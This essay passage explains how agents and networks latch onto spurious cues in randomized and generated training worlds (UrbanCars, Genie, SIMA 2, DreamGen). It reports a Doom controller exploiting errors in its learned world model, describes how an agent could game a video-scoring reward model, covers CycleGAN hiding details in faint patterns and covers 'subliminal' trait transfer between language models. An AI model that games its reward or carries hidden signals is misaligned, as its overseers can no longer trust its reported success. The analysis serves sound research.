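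These cases cannot show how common unlisted cues are. Researchers are more likely to publish a surprising cue than a search that found nothing, which makes the problem look more common than it is. The literature also omits cues that nobody has found, which makes the problem look less common. The comparison of 19 models gives a rate, but only for one cue in one class of image.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

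Li and colleagues also built a dataset, UrbanCars, to study images with more than one spurious cue. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The network classifies the car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, with alleys behind urban cars and forest roads behind country cars. The extra object also matches 95% of the time, such as a fire hydrant next to an urban car or a cow next to a country car.

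The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of training images and both mismatch in 0.25%. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, there are 8,000 training images, so both cues mismatch in about 20. The 500 test images include every combination equally often.

The table compares ordinary training with a method that learns a separate classifier for each value of a labelled cue. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues mismatch.

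| Cues labelled for training | Accuracy with the usual mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object only | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Correcting for either the background or the object made the network depend more on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the fairground game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They tested four methods, each with labels for one cue at a time, and the unlabelled cue became more harmful in all eight cases. Each combination had about 125 test images, so small differences could be chance, but the largest are far too large to be.

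When both cues mismatched (last column), accuracy fell less than with ordinary training in all eight cases. Correcting for one cue therefore helped in the worst situation, even though it hurt when only the other cue was misleading.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model in which each cue adds evidence for or against an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's shape contributes 2 points, the background 3 and the object 3. A cue that matches the car adds its points, a mismatched cue subtracts them, and the answer is right if the total is above zero.

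- If only the object mismatches, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the answer is right.
- If training then removes the influence of the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The background had been cancelling out the misleading object.
- If both mismatch, the total is 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 before the correction and −1 after it, which is still wrong but closer to right.
- If training removes both influences, the total is always 2.

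Alavi proves that in this model, randomizing more cues never lowers accuracy in the worst combination, although it can lower accuracy in others. Designers need to randomize only enough cues for the real feature to outweigh all the remaining ones together. The proof assumes that the cues are independent once the label is fixed and that each edit leaves the real feature unchanged. Alavi reports the same overall pattern in deep networks trained on synthetic and real images.

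When a team using domain randomization randomizes a new variable, it should also test the effects of changing other variables. A robot trained with random textures may cope well with new textures but rely more on the lighting than before. Tests need to change several variables separately and together, so the number of tests grows quickly. Ten variables that each either match or mismatch give 1,024 combinations.

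General-purpose alterations do not avoid the problem. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, increased the accuracy lost to a mismatched background in UrbanCars from 15.3 to 45.0 points. On ImageNet, making networks less dependent on texture increased the accuracy gained from the watermark on cartons from 30 to 36 points. That increase is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so 6 points is three images.

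Li and colleagues reduced both problems in UrbanCars with a method that trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration and another to judge which kind an image contains. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both cues mismatched and stayed at 96.7% with the usual mix. But people had to specify which kinds of cue to alter. *MiMu* (2025) proposes another method for handling several cues at once, and lists unknown cues and interactions between cues among the problems it leaves open. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests usually check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing known shortcuts can push the model towards unknown ones.

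### Looking for cues in a model's mistakes

Alavi also tried to automate the search for candidate cues, using a program that collects images a trained network gets wrong or is unsure about, along with images it classifies correctly and confidently. One AI model captions both groups, and another turns the differences into guesses, such as "the background is usually water". The program then edits the images to change the suspected cue. If the network's answers shift more than they do after an irrelevant edit of the same kind, the program adds the cue to the list and randomizes it when retraining the network.

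When the program could choose from a library of exact edits for each dataset, it picked the right ones, and on UrbanCars and one other dataset it outperformed methods that use human labels. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six datasets but did less well than with exact edits.

In a simulation where the remaining cues always matched the label, one edit that accidentally changed the real feature, among 1,000 examples, reduced accuracy in the worst combination to zero. Penalizing large weights in the network made it more tolerant of these errors. The same mistake could occur in a robot simulator if it randomized an object's shape so widely that a cup sometimes became a bowl, but still rewarded the robot for picking up a "cup".

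This search improves on waiting for someone to notice an odd result, and it suits cues that a caption can describe, such as the carton watermark. It is less likely to find lens fringes or the unidentified signs of race, because the captions would not describe them. It also requires images in which the cue fails, because a cue that always matches the label causes no mistakes.

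## Training worlds produced by generative models

Alavi's program uses a generative model to change one feature of an existing picture. Newer systems generate the entire world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a text description into a scene that a person or a program can move through at 24 frames per second. Genie 3 is a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It produces each frame from earlier frames and the latest action, so no hand-written code stores the positions of the walls or the friction of the floor.

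### Control by prompt

In a hand-written simulator, every property has a value in the program, so designers can randomize it once they think to add it to a list such as ADR's. A generated world offers far fewer controls. The user supplies a prompt, and a random seed selects one of the many worlds that fit it. Google's *Ask a Techspert* recommends starting with an image and some text about how the scene behaves, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach and a note that the sea is choppy. The model fills in everything else from regularities in its training data. A designer can ask for an icy floor, but cannot set its friction coefficient or look up the value the model in effect uses.

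Let c be the prompt, G the goal feature and U a feature that the prompt does not mention. The generator draws the two together from

p(G, U | c) = p(G | c) · p(U | G, c).

The last factor, which the model learned from data, describes how the surroundings depend on the goal. Using more seeds produces more samples from this factor but does not remove the dependence.

Suppose a robot must learn to fetch a mug, and its designers write a prompt for a kitchen with a mug in it. They use four variations of the weather outside the window, five of the furniture, and 50 seeds for each combination, which gives 1,000 kitchens. The robot can't use the weather or the furniture to predict where the mug is. But people often keep mugs beside coffee machines, so the generator might put the mug there in 960 of the 1,000 kitchens. A robot that goes to the coffee machine and grabs the nearest small object would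 succeed about 96% of the time. The other 40 kitchens are counterexamples, but 4% is below the share that domain randomization needed in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze game.

The mug may also tend to appear near the centre of the first frame, in good light and with its handle showing, because people photograph objects that way. Nobody requested these patterns. Jakobi could check his short simulator line by line, but a designer can find the coffee machine problem only by looking at the kitchens and noticing it.

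### Which agents have trained in generated worlds

Google DeepMind has presented Genie as a source of training worlds since at least 2024, but has mostly used these worlds to test its agents. The table lists what the company has reported for SIMA, its agent that follows instructions in 3D games, and for later agents.

| Generated worlds | Agent | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 (2024) | SIMA | Testing |
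| Genie 3 (2025) | SIMA | Testing |
| Genie 3 (2025) | SIMA 2, main version | Testing |
| Genie 3 (2025) | SIMA 2, separate preliminary run | Training in cities, testing in nature |
| Genie 4 (2026) | Agents based on Gemini | Demonstrations |

Google DeepMind (2024) made each Genie 2 world from a single generated image. With Genie 3, researchers gave the SIMA agent a goal but did not give it to Genie 3, so the world responded only to the agent's actions (Google DeepMind, *Create your own worlds*).

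The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA 2, its second agent, from a Gemini language model and trained it on research environments and commercial video games. The team then placed the agent in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, where it could walk to particular points of interest. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the team describes it as qualitative and gives no success rate.

In the preliminary run, SIMA 2 did train in generated worlds. The team used urban Genie 3 worlds for training and natural ones for testing. SIMA 2 attempted tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and a Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones, which included walking to a red mushroom.

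Forests and candy stores look very different, so the agent's improvement in the nature worlds is good evidence that it learned more than the layout of particular streets. But Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, so any pattern common to its cities and forests was present in both training and testing. For example, an agent that walked towards the most brightly coloured object might find both the lollipop and the mushroom. The team did not report a test that would distinguish this strategy from following the instruction.

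Scoring also works differently in a generated world. A hand-written simulator can use stored coordinates to check whether the gripper is touching the mug, but a generated world has none, so a second model determines the reward from video. The team adjusted that model's scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings. If the model sometimes scores standing near a shelf as finding the lollipop, the agent can learn to stand near shelves.

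Other researchers have trained agents in learned versions of a single game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent inside a model of Minecraft built from recorded play. The agent then obtained diamonds in the actual game, which takes a long sequence of steps. Researchers can check this agent against the original game, but they have no original to use for a candy store that Genie 3 has made up.

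Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Users can change the weather or add people and objects while the world is running, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind thinks such worlds could train agents like SIMA. It also describes an experiment in which a Gemini model divided robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, but published examples like this one are closer to rehearsal than to training.

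### An agent that exploited its learned world

The first well-known warning about such training came from a much simpler world model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) imitated a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the player's action and the events so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation and moved it to the real game. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

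In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games and made fireballs fade as they formed in others. Both tricks exploited errors in the second network's predictions and would not work in the real game. The controller could find those errors more easily because it received that network's internal memory as an input. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent in this position as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network".

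Ha and Schmidhuber made the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. Their second network gives probabilities for several possible next events, and the temperature, τ, controls how the program chooses among them. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of throwing a fireball at τ = 1, the chance falls to about 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and to less than one in three billion at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16%.

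The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of the real scenario. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
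| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful for the real one. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it did not need a trick to survive. Raising the temperature to 1.15 lowered the score in the learned game and raised it in the real one, well above the 750 required to solve the task. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard and the real score fell, although it varied less from game to game.

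The standard deviations measure variation between games, not between training runs, so retraining might change the best temperature, but the difference between the results at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 is too large to doubt.

Temperature adds randomness to everything the network predicts, so designers don't need to list the nuisance variables. But it only changes the odds of events to which the network already assigns some probability. The learned game could not track the exact number of monsters, and extra randomness does not correct that kind of mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber also found the best temperature by testing in the real game, which is much easier with Doom than with a robot.

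SIMA 2 sees only the picture on the screen, so it cannot read the world model's memory as the Doom controller did. It could still exploit visible errors. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that objects in Genie 4 can abruptly change or vanish. An agent searching for a lollipop in such a world might learn to look away from an empty shelf and back until one appeared.

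### Information that people cannot see in generated data

Inspecting generated worlds is a limited safeguard because people cannot see everything in them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs contain predictive features that people cannot perceive. Generated images can also contain such features because of how the generator learned.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that translate aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training required the first network's maps to look like real maps and the second network to recover the original photographs from them. The second network recovered details that were not visible in the maps, such as the objects on a roof, because the first had encoded them in a faint, fine-grained pattern that the second had learned to decode.

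Engineers use related translators to make simulated images look like photographs before training robots on them. If the hidden pattern encoded the simulated position of a cube, a robot could learn to read the pattern and then fail with a real camera. Chu and colleagues did not train a robot, so this remains a possibility. The pattern arises because the translator is trained so that the original image can be recovered, and training a generator without that requirement creates no comparable pressure to hide information.

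Language models can pass on information that is even harder to find. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output not in the required numerical format and trained a "student" model on the rest, which contained no reference to owls that a reader could recognize. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

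The effect mostly required teacher and student to start from the same underlying model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let d be the small change to the network's internal numbers that gave the teacher its trait. To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's output on any input by Jd, where J records how sensitive the output is to each internal number. When a student with the same starting numbers takes a small step towards copying that output, its own numbers change in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is

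dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from different numbers, its J is different and the argument fails.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later traced most of the effect to rare places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written a different next word or digit. Excluding those places from training largely removed the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

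These results are only indirect evidence about generated worlds, because they concern a model's preferences rather than a cue for the location of a goal, and because an agent in Genie 3 is not learning to copy Genie 3's output. They do show that generated data can look clean and still contain unwanted information.

### A cue created by balancing the data

Generated images can also introduce one cue while removing another. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) examines a common remedy for unbalanced datasets, generating images of the missing combinations. Its example is a set of photographs in which big dogs appear mostly indoors.

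In a hypothetical example, the set has 900 pictures of big dogs indoors and 100 outdoors, and 100 of small dogs indoors and 900 outdoors. A team adds 800 synthetic pictures of big dogs outdoors and 800 of small dogs indoors. Every combination now has 900 pictures, so the background alone doesn't predict the dog's size. But every synthetic indoor picture shows a small dog, while 90% of the real indoor pictures show a big one, and the pattern is reversed outdoors. A network that recognizes both the background and the generator's style can therefore reach 94% accuracy without using the dog's size, by classifying all 1,600 synthetic pictures and 1,800 of the 2,000 real ones correctly.

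On new photographs, which are all real, this network will treat an indoor background as a sign of a big dog, as it would have without the synthetic pictures. The team's record of backgrounds would show a perfectly balanced dataset, because it has no column for whether a picture is real.

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy is to train a network first on a balanced set of synthetic pictures and then on real ones, so it never trains on a mixture in which the generator's style predicts the answer. They report that this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 20% over earlier methods on three datasets. The second stage still uses unbalanced photographs, so the network can relearn the old cue unless the training also corrects for it. The researchers also combined their method with standard corrections.

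A robot trained only in generated worlds sees no real images, so it cannot learn to treat the generator's style as a cue. It could if a team generated worlds only for rare situations, such as a child running into the road, and used recorded driving for everything else, because the style would then predict danger.

### Moving the goal by prompt

Placing the goal at random works only if the background already exists. A prompt can specify the goal before there is a background. If it mentions a mug on the floor, the generator draws the whole kitchen to match, perhaps adding a spill, a pet or a toppled chair. Another prompt puts the mug on a shelf, and the generator draws a tidier room. Because the rest of the room varies with the mug's position, that position can still be predicted from the surroundings.

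Genie 4 can add an object to an existing world while the scene continues, but the edit may also change other things. According to News.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind acknowledges that details can shift in long sessions or after several changes. This suggests that an edit may affect more than the object it names, but doesn't show whether the other changes depend on where the object goes. If they are unrelated to the goal, they only add noise. But if every edit slightly blurs the wallpaper, and only the worlds with an unusual mug position were edited, the blur becomes a cue for that position.

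Designers could avoid that particular cue by editing every world, including those in which the mug ends up where it started. They could also choose the goal after generating the world, by having a program pick a target at random from the objects in a finished kitchen. The choice then cannot affect how the kitchen is generated. SIMA 2's training comes close to this, because the task is separate from the world. However, a Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable in the current scene, so the choice of task depends on what the scene contains. Even a random choice leaves each object in its usual place, with the mug still next to the coffee machine.

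A team can test for the problem by adapting Puli and colleagues' idea of destroying the meaningful part of an image. The team could cover the goal object and its shadow in each picture, then train a network to guess the object's position from what remains. Chance-level accuracy would not rule out the problem, because the network may have missed a cue that the robot will find.

### Variety that no designer would list

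The same learned regularities are the main argument for generated worlds. Tobin and colleagues used simple patterns, while a generator adds puddles, dappled shade, worn paint and stickers on the refrigerator without anyone having to think of them. It will break many correlations that a hand-written simulator keeps perfect by accident, such as the one involving the pure black shadow in the opening example.

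Robot trials support this argument. In *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images* (2024), Yu, Yang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with pictures from an image generator. A physics simulator computed the robot's movements and the shape of the terrain, and the generator added realistic surfaces to that shape. In 20 real-world trials with each object, the robot reached a traffic cone 100% of the time and a football 85% of the time. A robot trained with conventional randomized textures did so 70% and 35% of the time.

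As in the older method, the simulator sets the cone's position, so the program can choose that position at random and check the cone's coordinates to give the reward. The generator receives the shape of the whole scene, including the cone, so it may still paint the ground near a cone differently from other ground. But it cannot move the cone to a more typical place.

The researchers also found that different seeds with the same prompt produced rather similar pictures, so they had a language model write a large number of varied prompts. Much of the variety therefore still came from a list, though one far longer than a person would have written.

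Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used generated video for the movements as well. They adapted a video model to a humanoid robot and gave the model a starting image and an instruction. Another network then estimated which motor commands would produce the movements in the resulting video. The human demonstrations covered only picking up and placing objects in one room. Training on the generated videos raised the robot's average success at new kinds of action from 11.2% to 43.2%. In new rooms, success rose from zero to 28.5%.

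These are substantial gains on physical robots, and a hand-written list of textures and friction ranges could not have supplied new actions. The baseline robot had no data on those actions, so the comparison shows that generated data helps, but not how it compares with the same amount of real data. Even with generated data, the robot failed in most attempts. As with Tobin and colleagues' grasping trials, the success rate cannot show which cues the robot relies on. These could include regularities found in both the generator's output and ordinary rooms.
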